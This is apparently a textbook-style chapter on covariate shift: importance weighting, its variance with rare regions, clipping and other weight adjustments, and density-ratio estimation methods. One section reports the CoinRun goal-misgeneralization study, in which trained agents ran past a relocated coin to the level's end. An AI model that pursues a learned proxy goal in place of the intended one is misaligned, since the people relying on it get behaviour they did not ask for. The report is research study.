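Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, used the tie between labellings to prove theorems about every possible algorithm. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs, with no limit on the number of either. Its goal is a classifier whose deployment error is close to that of the best classifier in a given class.

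One theorem uses the line of alternating points. All the odd points, which training draws, have label 0. The even points, which deployment draws, are either all 0 or all 1. Both versions satisfy covariate shift, the two input distributions are almost indistinguishable by thresholds, and in both versions some threshold has no deployment error. But the training labels are the same in both versions, so no algorithm can use them to determine which version is true. For every algorithm and every pair of sample sizes, one of the two versions gives a deployment error of at least 50% with probability at least one half. The theorem doesn't contradict Mohri's bound, because no threshold produces the alternating labels of the second version.

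The other theorem concerns data for which a single classifier has low error in both training and deployment. Its construction also shows how reweighting can backfire. Training inputs are spread between 0 and 1 and have label 1, except for those between 0.85 and 0.95, which have label 0. All deployment inputs lie above 0.95. A threshold at 0.85 errs on 5% of training inputs and a threshold at 1 errs on 10%, so ordinary training picks 0.85 and labels every deployment input 0. Reweighting puts the weight on the training inputs above 0.95, which have label 1, so it picks the threshold at 1 and labels every deployment input 1.

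Reweighting reduces the deployment error from 100% to 0 if the deployment labels are all 1, and raises it from 0 to 100% if they are all 0. To make the second version consistent with covariate shift, Ben-David and colleagues again alternate the points above 0.95 between training and deployment. True density ratios then don't exist, but a method that matches interval probabilities, such as one proposed by Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, would still put the weight on the neighbouring training points.

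*Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) also reviews an earlier bound, which limits a classifier's deployment error to its training error plus two terms. The first measures how far apart the training and deployment input distributions are relative to the given class of classifiers, and the second is the lowest combined training and deployment error achieved by any classifier in that class. The theorems show that a guarantee requires both terms to be small, and that assuming covariate shift can't replace either condition. However, they concern the worst labelling for each algorithm. Dong and colleagues object that such worst-case analyses give too much influence to hard but rare problems, and a developer with good reason to expect neighbouring points to share a label can dismiss the alternating version.

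Ben-David and colleagues separate the supports only for clarity, and point out that giving each uncovered point a very small training probability would change nothing essential. How small depends on the sample size. If the even points together have a training probability of one in a million, a training set of 1,000 contains none of them 99.9% of the time, and the two versions then can't be told apart. A training set of 10 million would contain about ten of them, and their labels would show which version is true.

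### A region with slight coverage

Suppose that a region of the input space has probability 0.0001 in training and 0.1 in deployment. Q covers P, and the weight in the region is 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000. The model errs on every input in the region and nowhere else, so its deployment risk is exactly 0.1. With 1,000 training examples, each example from the region adds 1,000/1,000 = 1 to the weighted average. The estimate is therefore just the number of training examples that happen to fall in the region:

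- It is 0 with probability 0.9999^1000 ≈ 90.5%.
- It is 1 with probability 9.0%.
- It is 2 or more with probability 0.5%.

These values average 0.1, so the estimate is unbiased, but it is never close to 0.1. About nine in ten developers would conclude that the model makes no errors, and the rest would conclude that it is always wrong.

The estimate here is unbiased but too low in most samples because its distribution is strongly skewed. It can't fall more than 0.1 below the true risk, since a weighted average of non-negative losses can't be negative, but it can be 0.9 or more above. For the errors to average to zero, the small underestimates have to be about nine times as frequent as the large overestimates. The same happens whenever much of the risk comes from inputs that are rare in training and have large weights. If these inputs have total probability ρ in training, a training set of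 n examples contains none of them with probability (1 − ρ)^n, or about exp(−nρ). The weighted average then leaves them out, just as it would if they lay outside the training support.

| Training examples | Expected number in the region | Estimate below 0.1 | Estimate above 0.1 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 26% | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 46% | 42% | 0.03 |
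| 1,000,000 | 100 | 49% | 47% | 0.01 |

In the remaining cases the estimate is exactly 0.1. The optimism fades once the training set contains several examples from the region, but a standard error of one percentage point requires a million training examples. About 900 labelled deployment examples would give the same precision.

Kimura and Hino mention experiments from 2016 by Kouw and Loog in which various weighted estimates consistently underestimated the expected error, but do not give a cause. A sample that lacks heavily weighted inputs would produce this pattern, and so would evaluating a model on the examples used to train it.

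Slight coverage can also mislead model selection. Suppose a second model errs on 5% of inputs outside the region and on none inside it, so its deployment risk is 4.5%. In the 90% of samples that miss the region, the first model has an estimated risk of 0 and the second about 4.5%, so weighted minimisation selects the first, whose true risk is 10%. When the sample contains one example from the region, that example carries more than half of the total weight, so the choice depends mainly on a single label, which could be wrong.

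For a model that fits the training distribution very well, Ben-David's slides give a guarantee that the deployment error is at most the largest weight times the training-distribution error. The first model reaches this limit exactly, since it errs on 0.01% of training inputs and 1,000 × 0.01% is 10%. To guarantee a deployment error below 1% this way, a developer would need a training-distribution error below 0.001% and far more than 1,000 examples to verify it.

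Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that the variance of importance weighting is very large or infinite unless the two distributions are close. In this example, the distributions differ only in where they put about a tenth of their probability, and most developers would see a perfect score with no sign of the large variance.

### The coin in CoinRun

A 2022 experiment illustrates the difference between no coverage and slight coverage. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards instead of labels, on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end.

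"Get the coin" and "run to the end" earn the same reward on every such training level, so they tie under any weighting of the levels, as g and g′ do. The agent's behaviour on new levels then depends on which strategy the network and training method lead it to learn. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random position in a small percentage of levels, and those agents missed the coin much less often.

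Suppose the coin is moved in 2% of training levels and in all deployment levels. Then neither d2 nor any level's weight exceeds 50. Among 100,000 training levels, about 2,000 have a moved coin, and an agent that ignores the coin loses reward on many of them, which breaks the tie even without weights. The number of examples in a region matters more here than the region's share of the training set. Slight coverage was almost worthless in the example above because the expected number of training examples in the region was 0.1.

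### Small weights that the learner does not know

Even when every weight is small, a learner that has to infer the weights from samples may need an enormous amount of data. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, proved this for problems that look very favourable. As Ben-David's slides state the theorem, no weight exceeds 2, and the learner knows a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect classifier for deployment. Yet for any finite set of possible inputs X there is such a class for which no algorithm can reach error ε with failure probability δ if the training and deployment samples together number fewer than

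√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) |X|).

With 10^12 possible inputs and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 775,000.

In a simple example of the difficulty, half of the possible inputs have label 1 and half have label 0, in no recognisable pattern. Training samples all of them uniformly, while deployment samples only those with label 1 or only those with label 0. The learner knows that all deployment inputs have the same label, but not which one. If it knew the weights, which are all 0 or 2, the first training example with weight 2 would reveal the deployment label. Without the weights, it must find an input that occurs in both the training and deployment samples. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, the probability of a match is about one in a million.

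Ben-David and Urner also found settings in which nearly the same number of examples is enough and most of them can be unlabelled deployment inputs. The number of labelled examples needed then depends on the VC dimension in the usual way, not on the size of the input space.

In the hard case, the labels of nearby inputs don't help predict an input's label. Ben-David's slides describe a guarantee for the opposite case, in which labels rarely change between neighbours except in regions with few inputs. The learner gives each deployment input the label of its nearest training input and needs no weights. But with d input coordinates and n training examples, the main error term shrinks only as n^(−1/(d+1)). Halving it takes 8 times as much training data with two coordinates and about 2,000 times as much with ten.

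### Coverage with many variables

Developers often add input variables to make the covariate shift assumption more plausible, as with age in the blood pressure example. Adding covariates involves a similar trade-off in causal inference. To compare treated with untreated people, statisticians assume that the recorded covariates account for every relevant difference between the groups and that the groups overlap. Strict overlap means that the probability of treatment, given the covariates, is always at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), more covariates usually make the assumption about relevant differences more plausible, but overlap less plausible because treatment becomes easier to predict.

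*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that strict overlap is a demanding condition because it limits the average difference between the groups' covariate means, and this limit tightens as the number of covariates grows.

A similar limit for importance weights follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Suppose that the d coordinates of the training inputs are uncorrelated and have standard deviation 1, and that deployment shifts their means by δ_1, …, δ_d. Then

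δ_1² + … + δ_d² ≤ d2(P||Q) − 1 ≤ M − 1,

where M is the largest weight. If M is 100, the typical (root-mean-square) shift can be about one standard deviation with 100 coordinates, but only a tenth of one with 10,000. Keeping the weights bounded as coordinates accumulate requires almost all of them to have nearly the same mean in training and deployment. The limit is much looser when the coordinates are strongly correlated, since 10,000 near-copies of one variable are hardly more informative than one.

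Some statisticians check overlap geometrically. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) describes King and Zeng's criterion, under which a prediction is interpolation if the new point lies in the convex hull of the old points, the smallest convex region containing them all. King and Zeng noted that this criterion is hard to satisfy in moderate and high dimensions.

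Even without any shift, a deployment input can lie outside the range of the training sample while still being inside the training support. Suppose we have 1,000 training inputs with independent continuous coordinates and draw one more input from the same distribution. The new input falls beyond the training extremes in any given coordinate with probability 2/1,001. With 100 coordinates, this happens in at least one coordinate 18% of the time, and with 1,000 coordinates, 86% of the time. Any such input is outside the convex hull of the training inputs. But P equals Q, so every weight is 1 and the plain average is a good estimate of the risk.

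### Methods for partial coverage

The most cautious response is to report a range. If the support is known and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the developer can estimate u as the share of unlabelled deployment inputs outside the support, and add it to the weighted average to get the upper end. This requires no assumption about the labels of those inputs, but the range is useful only if u is small. Another response, which statisticians call trimming, is to drop the cases without overlap. The estimate then describes only the remaining population, so it is relevant to a deployed model only if the model gives no answer on the dropped cases.

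Mandoline, a method from Chen and colleagues, estimates a fixed model's deployment performance by weighting on a few properties of the input. The user writes short functions that sort inputs into groups, or slices, for example by whether a film review contains the word "not". The method then estimates density ratios for the slices instead of the full inputs. This can restore coverage, because the training data may contain every slice even if it lacks many of the individual inputs.

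Chen and colleagues divide the properties of an input into those that shift and matter and that the user knows about (g), those that shift and matter but that the user has missed (h), those that shift but are irrelevant to the labels and the model's errors (a), and those that do not shift (b). If training covers g and h, then

R_P = E_Q[ (p(g, h) / q(g, h)) · ℓ ],

so the irrelevant properties can be left out of the weights even if they have no overlap at all. If the user has missed nothing, weighting on g is exact. Otherwise the estimate is biased, and unlabelled data cannot reveal by how much. Suppose that every training scan comes from an old scanner and every deployment scan from a new one. Weighting on the patients' age alone is correct if the scanner doesn't affect the model's errors for patients of a given age, but no label from the new scanner is available to test this.

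In experiments on text and images, Mandoline reduced the estimation error by a factor of up to 3 compared with standard weighting when the slices captured the shift completely, and by a factor of up to 2 when they were noisy and incomplete. These reductions depend on how well the users chose the slices. In one sentiment analysis test, Mandoline closely tracked drops in accuracy as large as 23 percentage points.

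Labels from deployment remove the need for such judgments. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, assume a small labelled sample from the deployment distribution. They split it into examples inside and outside the training support, and add two estimates of risk: a weighted average over the training data for the covered part, and a plain average over the labelled deployment examples for the uncovered part. In the notation above, the sum is

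E_Q[w ℓ] + u · E_P[ℓ | x not in S].

In the A/B/C example, suppose 100 labelled deployment examples include 20 of type C, and the model errs on 6 of these. With 1,000 training examples in the expected proportions, the combined estimate is 13.6% + 0.2 × 30% = 19.6%. If the share of type C is known, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.0 for an estimate from the 100 deployment examples alone. The developer must also be able to tell which examples lie outside the support. This is easy with three types of input but difficult with images or text, where a learned classifier has to identify those examples.

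## Clipped, flattened and normalised weights

Where training data are sparse, exact weights give an estimate that is right on average but far off in almost every sample. A developer without labelled deployment examples can make the estimate steadier by giving inputs that are rare in training less weight than p/q, but this introduces a systematic error. Most practical versions of importance weighting reduce the weights in some way, and they differ in how much of the deployment risk they ignore.

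### The bias and variance of a replacement weight

Suppose the developer multiplies each loss by some other positive function u(x), and let R̂_u(h) be the resulting average over the training examples. Since R_P(h) is E_Q[w ℓ], the error has two parts:

R_P(h) − R̂_u(h) = E_Q[(w − u) ℓ] + (E_Q[u ℓ] − R̂_u(h)).

The first part is a bias, which more data cannot reduce. The second is sampling error, which depends on u and not on w. Cortes and colleagues bound it with their theorem for unbounded losses. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

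|R_P(h) − R̂_u(h)| ≤ |E_Q[(w − u) ℓ]| + 2^(5/4) · V_u · [(k log(2en/k) + log(4/δ)) / n]^(3/8).

Here k is again the pseudo-dimension. V_u is the square root of the second moment of the product of u and the loss, taken under Q or in the sample, whichever is larger. The theorem requires a finite second moment for u but not for w, so it also covers cases where d2 is infinite.

For a single model fixed in advance, the trade-off is exact:

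mean squared error = (E_Q[(w − u) ℓ])² + Var_Q(u ℓ) / n.

In the earlier example, a region has probability 0.0001 in training and 0.1 in deployment, and the model errs only there. The true weight of 1,000 contributes 0.0001 × 1,000² = 100 to the second moment and 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1, the whole deployment risk, to the expected estimate. Capping the weight at 100 reduces these contributions to 1 and 0.01. With 1,000 training examples, the typical (root-mean-square) error falls from 0.32 to 0.095, nearly all of it bias. This is barely better than reporting a risk of zero without looking at any data, which would be off by 0.1. With more than about 12,000 examples, the exact weights are more accurate.

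The same cap works well for a model that errs on 10% of inputs everywhere. Its deployment risk is also 0.1, but only a tenth of that comes from the region. With 1,000 examples, the risk estimate's typical error is 0.10 with exact weights and 0.016 with the cap. Whether a cap helps therefore depends on where the model's errors fall, which the developer doesn't know when the region has hardly any labels.

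### Clipping

Clipping replaces w(x) with min(w(x), θ) for a cap θ. The second moment of the clipped weights is at most θ, however far apart P and Q are, because the square of a clipped weight is at most θ times that weight, and the clipped weights average at most 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bias is at most the share of deployment inputs whose weight exceeds the cap. By Markov's inequality, that share is at most d2/θ. Raising the cap therefore lowers this limit on the bias but raises the limit on the variance.

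Clipping the weights can make a useless guarantee usable. For Gaussian inputs shifted by one standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality gave a margin of 2.3 for 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence. If the developer clips the weights at 64, Bernstein's inequality applies to the clipped losses and gives a margin of 0.12. The bias from clipping adds at most 2.72/64 = 0.04, for a total of 0.16.

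The cap that minimises this total grows in proportion to √n. With such a cap, the bias and the sampling error both shrink as 1/√n. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright proved in 2023 that, for kernel regression with a finite d2, suitably truncated weights achieve the best possible rate of convergence, apart from logarithmic factors.

In the two-Gaussian simulation, however, clipping never helped. Cortes and colleagues tried it with a training spread of 0.75 times the deployment spread and saw no change until they capped the largest 1% of the weights, when the error went up.

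The theorem and the simulation are compatible because they use different kinds of cap. The theorem's cap rises with the sample size n, so the share of deployment inputs it affects approaches zero. If a rule instead caps the largest 1% of weights, its cap settles at the 99th percentile of the training weights as n grows, and the bias remains. In the example with the rare region, the 99th percentile is 0.9, so this rule would give inputs from the region the same weight as all others. The best cap for the model that errs only in that region is about 1,000/(1 + 10,000/n), which is 91 for 1,000 examples, 500 for 10,000 and 909 for 100,000.

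A rate of convergence also describes the hardest problems in a class and ignores constant factors, so it does not predict whether clipping will help in a particular simulation. In that simulation, the largest weights were mostly on the few training inputs near the upper deployment cluster, whose labels were the main evidence for the better line. Cortes and colleagues had also computed the weights exactly, and they expect clipping to help less when large weights are real than when they come from errors in estimating w.

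### Averaging within quantiles

Cortes and colleagues had more success with quantile weights. The developer sorts the inputs by weight, divides them into groups of equal size, and gives every input the average weight of its group. Clipping discards excess weight, but this method spreads it across the group, so the weights still average 1. The bias is the covariance between weight and loss within a group, averaged over the groups. It is zero if, within each group, the model errs as often on the heavier inputs as on the lighter ones.

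To choose the number of groups, Cortes and colleagues simplify their bound so that it no longer depends on the hypothesis. Leaving aside sampling error in the second moment, the developer minimises

E_Q[|w − u|] + γ √(E_Q[u²]),

where γ sets the price of variance. A small γ favours many groups, and in the limit each example keeps its own weight. A large γ favours a single group, in which all examples count equally. In the simulation, they selected the number of groups by tenfold cross-validation, and the error fell faster than with plain importance weights.

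Quantile weights still fail if the critical inputs are a small part of their group. With 100 groups, the rare region is 1% of the top group, whose average weight is about 11. The expected estimate for the model that errs only in that region is 0.0011 instead of 0.1.

### Raising the weights to a power

Shimodaira's compromise was to flatten the weights by raising them to a power λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 all examples count equally, and at λ = 1 they have their full importance weights. For values in between, multiplying by the training density gives

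w(x)^λ q(x) = p(x)^λ q(x)^(1−λ),

so, apart from a constant factor, flattened weights are the exact importance weights for a distribution between Q and P. For two Gaussians of equal spread whose means differ by δ, that distribution is a Gaussian whose mean has moved only λδ. Once rescaled to average 1, the weights have a second moment of exp(λ²δ²). For a shift of two standard deviations, choosing λ = 0.5 reduces the second moment from 54.6 to 2.7.

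The square-root weight u = √w has a finite second moment for any P and Q, even when w does not, because E_Q[u²] = E_Q[w] = 1.

*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) describes how flattening affects a linear model fitted by least squares. As the sample grows, the fitted coefficients converge to the best ones for the intermediate distribution. If the model is misspecified, these generally differ from the best coefficients for deployment. If the model contains the true relation, the coefficients converge to the same values for every λ, and only the variance of the fit depends on λ. The best λ therefore depends on the noise, the size of the shift and the degree of misspecification.

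One way to choose the exponent is weighted cross-validation. Sugiyama and colleagues tested this on the straight-line problem described earlier and on a two-dimensional classification problem with 500 training examples. On the classification problem, the classifiers selected by weighted cross-validation had an average deployment error of 10.8%, compared with 13.2% for ordinary cross-validation and 9.0% for the best exponent in each run.

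Sugiyama and colleagues also tried flattening the weights on brain–computer interfaces, which translate electrical signals from the scalp into commands. These signals change between recording sessions, so a classifier trained in one session receives different inputs in the next. They used 14 data sets from five people and estimated the weights by fitting a Gaussian to each session. Compared with no weighting, the exponent chosen by weighted cross-validation lowered the error in five data sets, raised it in one and made no difference in eight, where the chosen exponent was 0.

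In eight of the 14 data sets, some positive exponent gave a lower test error than no weighting, and the best exponent was never above 0.6. This comparison is biased towards weighting, because Sugiyama and colleagues used the test labels to pick the best of 11 exponents, and each test set had at most 126 examples. A large shift also did not guarantee a large gain. For the person whose sessions had the largest estimated KL divergence (9.2), the best exponent lowered the error only from 21.3% to 20.0%, and weighted cross-validation chose an exponent of 0, which means no weighting.

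Sugiyama and colleagues point out that an unbiased estimate of risk can still lead to a poor choice, because the estimate also has variance. Weighted cross-validation evaluates every candidate with the full weights, so it is least reliable when flattening matters most. If the sample contains no input from the rare region, cross-validation cannot measure the model's performance there.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

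Self-normalisation divides the weighted sum of losses by W, the sum of the sample's weights, instead of by n. The weights applied to the losses then sum to one, so the estimate cannot exceed the largest loss. Developers often have to self-normalise because they may know w only up to a constant factor. W is the same for every hypothesis, so dividing by it does not change which one minimises the weighted loss. It changes the fitted model only if the training objective has another term, such as a penalty on large coefficients, because it changes the size of the loss relative to that term.

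The estimate is now biased, because W varies between samples and is largest when the sample contains inputs with large weights. In the example with the rare region, a sample of 1,000 with no input from the region still gives an estimate of 0. With one such input, W is about 1,900 and the estimate is 1,000/1,900 = 0.53 instead of 1. Averaged over all samples, the estimate is 0.051, about half the true risk. Its typical error is 0.16, about half that of the unnormalised estimate.

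Cortes and colleagues show that this bias disappears in large samples when d2 is finite, because an example's normalised weight differs from w/n by at most |1 − W/n|, and W/n converges to 1. Before W/n has converged, normalisation can hide that the sample is too small for the shift. If the shift is very large for the sample size, nearly all samples contain only tiny weights, so the unnormalised estimates of the probabilities of an event and its complement are both close to zero. Dividing by W makes the two estimates add up to 1, but one example then usually has most of the weight.

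### The relative density ratio

Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, changed the denominator of the ratio instead:

w_α(x) = p(x) / (α p(x) + (1 − α) q(x)) = w(x) / (α w(x) + 1 − α).

The relative weight is the weight that would be correct if a share α of the training inputs came from the deployment distribution. It equals w when α is 0 and 1 when α is 1. For any α above 0 it never exceeds 1/α, so it resembles clipping with a gradual limit. Yamada and colleagues wanted to measure the difference between two distributions, for instance to detect outliers. They argued that the relative ratio is always smoother than the ordinary one, which makes it easier to estimate from data.

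The next table compares these weights for the model that errs only in the rare region, whose true risk is 0.1.

| Weights | Weight in the region | Expected estimate, n = 1,000 | Typical error, n = 1,000 | Typical error, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.32 | 0.032 |
| Exact, divided by their sum | varies | 0.051 | 0.16 | 0.028 |
| Clipped at 100 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.090 |
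| Relative, α = 0.01 | 91 | 0.009 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| Square root | 32 | 0.003 | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| None | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

None of these estimates is useful with 1,000 examples. With 100,000, the sample contains about ten inputs from the region, and only the exact weights, normalised or not, give a good estimate. A developer who keeps the cap, α or exponent fixed as the data grow therefore gets a less accurate estimate than the data allow.

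Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) use the relative ratio in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* because the ordinary ratio can become enormous where the training density is small. They train classifiers on two sets of unlabelled data with known shares of positive cases, and their weights depend on the label as well as the input, so the setting is broader than covariate shift. Relative weights raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points in six of seven comparisons with the same method without weights, and lowered it by 0.3 points in the other. We can't tell from these comparisons whether ordinary weights would have done worse.

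### Adding an outcome model

All the methods so far alter the weights. A doubly robust estimator keeps them but applies them to a smaller quantity. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, first fit a flexible outcome model f̂(x) that predicts the label from the input. They then estimate the deployment risk of a simpler model h under squared error by

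(1/n) Σ ŵ(x_i) [(y_i − h(x_i))² − (f̂(x_i) − h(x_i))²] + (1/m) Σ (f̂(x′_j) − h(x′_j))²,

where ŵ is the estimated weight and x′_1, …, x′_m are unlabelled deployment inputs. The second sum treats the predictions of f̂ as if they were deployment labels. The first uses real labels from the training data to correct the resulting error.

The estimate leads to the right h in large samples if either ŵ or f̂ is correct. If the weights are correct, the two terms that compare f̂ with h have the same expectation and cancel, which leaves the ordinary weighted loss. If f̂ is correct, the expected value of the term in square brackets at any input is the variance of the label there. That variance does not depend on h, so wrong weights add the same constant to every candidate's risk and do not affect the choice between them.

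When ŵ and f̂ are both slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors. If each error shrinks as n^(−0.3), the product shrinks as n^(−0.6), which is faster than the ordinary sampling error of n^(−0.5). To obtain this result, Kato and colleagues split the data in two, fit ŵ and f̂ on one half, use them on the other, and then swap the halves. They also assume that the weights have an upper limit.

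In one simulation by Kato and colleagues, the true relation was quadratic and the simple model was linear. The mean squared error was 7.3 without weights, 3.8 with importance weights and 3.1 with the doubly robust estimator. Noise in the outcomes accounted for about 1 of each figure. When the simple model had the correct form, the doubly robust estimator did slightly worse than the others (1.08, against 1.01 without weights), which they attribute to splitting the data.

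Kernel regression, a flexible method, had an error of only 1.03 on the same data when used directly for prediction. If f̂ is that accurate, a developer could deploy it instead. Kato and colleagues intend their estimator for cases where the final model must be simple, and they credit most of the improvement to the flexible model inside the estimator.

The outcome model f̂ reduces the harm from large weights because they now multiply only its prediction errors. But double robustness is a property of large samples. If the training set has no examples from the rare region, f̂ has to extrapolate there. The unlabelled deployment inputs show that a tenth of deployment lies in the region, but if f̂ is wrong about the labels there, the training set has no heavily weighted example to correct the error.

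### Averaging over degrees of weighting

Zhang and colleagues avoid choosing one exponent by fitting a linear model for each exponent from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and taking a weighted average of the 11 models. The best average is at least as good as the best single model, because the average can put all its weight on that model. It can be strictly better when one model overestimates where another underestimates.

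The method sets the shares using an estimate of deployment error that requires no deployment labels. Zhang and colleagues take the fully weighted fit as a reference, because it is approximately unbiased in large samples even if the linear model is misspecified. Their criterion is the sum of two terms. The first is the average squared difference between the combined and reference predictions on unlabelled deployment inputs. This term alone would always select the reference. The second penalises noise that the combination shares with the reference, which favours the steadier fits with small exponents.

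When the model is misspecified, the error of the chosen average divided by the error of the best possible average approaches 1 as the sample grows. When the model is correct, a penalty that grows with n moves the shares towards the unweighted fit. The proofs assume squared error, a fixed number of coefficients and weights with an upper limit.

They tested the method on US birth records, predicting birth weights in 2024 from 2016 data. The table shows how much each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in the same repetition, averaged over 1,000 repetitions, in hundredths of a square kilogram.

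| Method | 50 training examples | 200 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average over exponents | 1.03 | 0.051 |
| Exponent chosen by weighted cross-validation | 1.10 | 0.070 |
| No weights | 1.12 | 0.088 |
| Weights clipped at the 90th percentile | 1.42 | 0.097 |
| Full weights | 1.42 | 0.099 |

Averaging performed best and full weighting worst of the ten methods compared, at all four sample sizes. The differences are small in practice. With 200 examples, every gap in the table is below 0.001 square kilograms, while a prediction that is off by 400 grams has a squared error of 0.16. Clipping barely improved on full weighting, which suggests that a few extreme weights were not the main problem in these data.

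In the simulations, the best degree of weighting depended on the noise. The unweighted fit did well when samples were small and outcomes noisy, because weighting increased variance more than it reduced bias. As the noise decreased, larger exponents became more competitive. Averaging was competitive throughout, though not always the best.

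## Estimating the weights from data

A developer who inherits a training set usually knows neither p nor q, but often has two sets of inputs, x_1, …, x_n from training and x′_1, …, x′_m from deployment. Estimating w requires no deployment labels because w depends only on the inputs.

One way to estimate the weights is to estimate p and q separately and divide p by q. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) objects to this mainly because density estimation is hard with many variables, since the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension. Division also magnifies errors in q where q is small. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.001 at some input, the weight is 100. An error of 0.0005 in q is minor for a density estimate, but it changes the weight to 67 or 200, depending on its sign.

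Another problem is that two good density estimates can have a poor ratio. Kernel density estimation, for example, puts a small Gaussian bump on each input and averages the bumps. Suppose training and deployment inputs are both standard normal, so that every weight is 1, and the bumps have a width of 0.3 for training and 0.5 for deployment. Each estimate is on average a blurred version of the true density, with more blur for deployment. At four standard deviations from the centre, the ratio of the average deployment estimate to the average training estimate is 2.4 instead of 1. Cross-validation can leave the ratio poor because it picks each width to suit its own density.

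Direct methods estimate w without estimating p or q. This can be much easier, because any complicated factor shared by the two densities cancels in their ratio. For example, log w is linear when p and q are Gaussians of equal spread.

### A classifier for the two samples

Pool all the inputs, and let z be 1 for deployment inputs and 0 for training inputs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a pooled input at x came from deployment is

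c(x) = m p(x) / (m p(x) + n q(x)).

Its odds, c(x)/(1 − c(x)), are (m/n) w(x), and therefore

w(x) = (n/m) · c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

A classifier trained to predict z thus supplies the weights. In the A/B example, take 1,000 training inputs (900 A, 100 B) and 500 deployment inputs (250 of each). The odds of deployment are 250/900 among the A inputs and 250/100 among the B inputs. Doubling these odds gives weights of 0.556 for A and 5 for B.

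Logistic regression, the usual choice, minimises the log loss on z and assumes that log w is a linear combination of chosen features. For Gaussians with equal spread, x is enough, but with different spreads the features must include x². Cross-validation can select the features, as in any classification problem. However, the classifier must give accurate probabilities, because moving c(x) from 0.99 to 0.995 roughly doubles the weight without changing the predicted class.

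### Kernel mean matching

Correct weights make the weighted average of any function over the training inputs agree with its plain average over deployment inputs, apart from sampling error. Kernel mean matching (KMM) looks for weights that achieve this for a large class of functions at once. It uses a kernel K(x, x′), a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical inputs and near 0 for distant ones. KMM minimises

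½ Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j K(x_i, x_j) − Σ_i w_i κ_i, where κ_i = (n/m) Σ_j K(x_i, x′_j).

The second term rewards weight on training inputs that have many deployment inputs nearby. The first term penalises weight on training inputs that are close together, since the weight can be divided among them. If K is 1 for inputs of the same type and 0 otherwise, every κ_i in the A/B example is 500. The solution is 500/900 for type A and 500/100 for type B, which are again the correct weights.

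KMM also limits each weight to a cap B and keeps the average weight within ε of 1. Sugiyama and colleagues followed earlier authors in setting B = 1,000 and ε = (√n − 1)/√n. This ε is so loose that with 100 training inputs, the average weight can be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.9.

The kernel width matters more, and KMM has no good way to choose it. The method gives weights only at the training inputs, so the developer can't test them on held-out inputs. Weighted cross-validation of the final model would be circular, because it requires the weights first.

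### KLIEP and least squares

Sugiyama and colleagues designed the Kullback–Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure (KLIEP) to solve this problem. It models the weight as a sum of Gaussian bumps with non-negative coefficients, centred on deployment inputs, where large weights are most likely. The product ŵ(x) q(x) is then an estimate of p(x), and KLIEP minimises the KL divergence from p to this estimate:

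E_P[log(p/(ŵ q))] = E_P[log w] − E_P[log ŵ].

Only the last term depends on ŵ, so KLIEP maximises the average of log ŵ over the deployment inputs. Multiplying ŵ by ever larger constants would raise this average without limit, so KLIEP requires ŵ to average 1 over the training inputs. For types A and B, this means maximising 0.5 log w_A + 0.5 log w_B subject to 0.9 w_A + 0.1 w_B = 1, which gives w_A ≈ 0.556 and w_B = 5.

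The problem is convex, so it has no misleading local optima. The developer can choose the bump width by holding out some deployment inputs and averaging log ŵ over them, which takes no data away from training. In a one-dimensional test with 200 training and 1,000 deployment inputs, the weights fluctuated wildly with narrow bumps and were too smooth with wide ones, but cross-validation found a good width.

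Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF), which Kanamori and colleagues proposed in 2009, minimises the mean squared error of the weights under Q. Since E_Q[w ŵ] = E_P[ŵ],

E_Q[(ŵ − w)²] = E_Q[ŵ²] − 2 E_P[ŵ] + d2(P||Q).

The last term does not depend on ŵ, and the developer can estimate the other two from samples. When ŵ is a linear combination of fixed functions, this is a quadratic problem, which reduces to a set of linear equations if there are no constraints. The formula assumes that d2 is finite.

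| Method | What it minimises | Where it gives weights | Usual assumption in the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Log loss in telling deployment from training inputs | Everywhere | log w has the chosen form |
| KMM | Distance between kernel averages | Training inputs only | Bounded weights |
| KLIEP | KL divergence from p to ŵ q | Everywhere | Weights between two positive constants |
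| LSIF | Squared error of the weights under Q | Everywhere | Bounded weights |

With two types of input, all four methods compare frequencies. With continuous inputs, they differ in which errors they penalise most. For example, LSIF is sensitive to errors on large weights, while KLIEP heavily penalises an estimated weight near zero on a deployment input.

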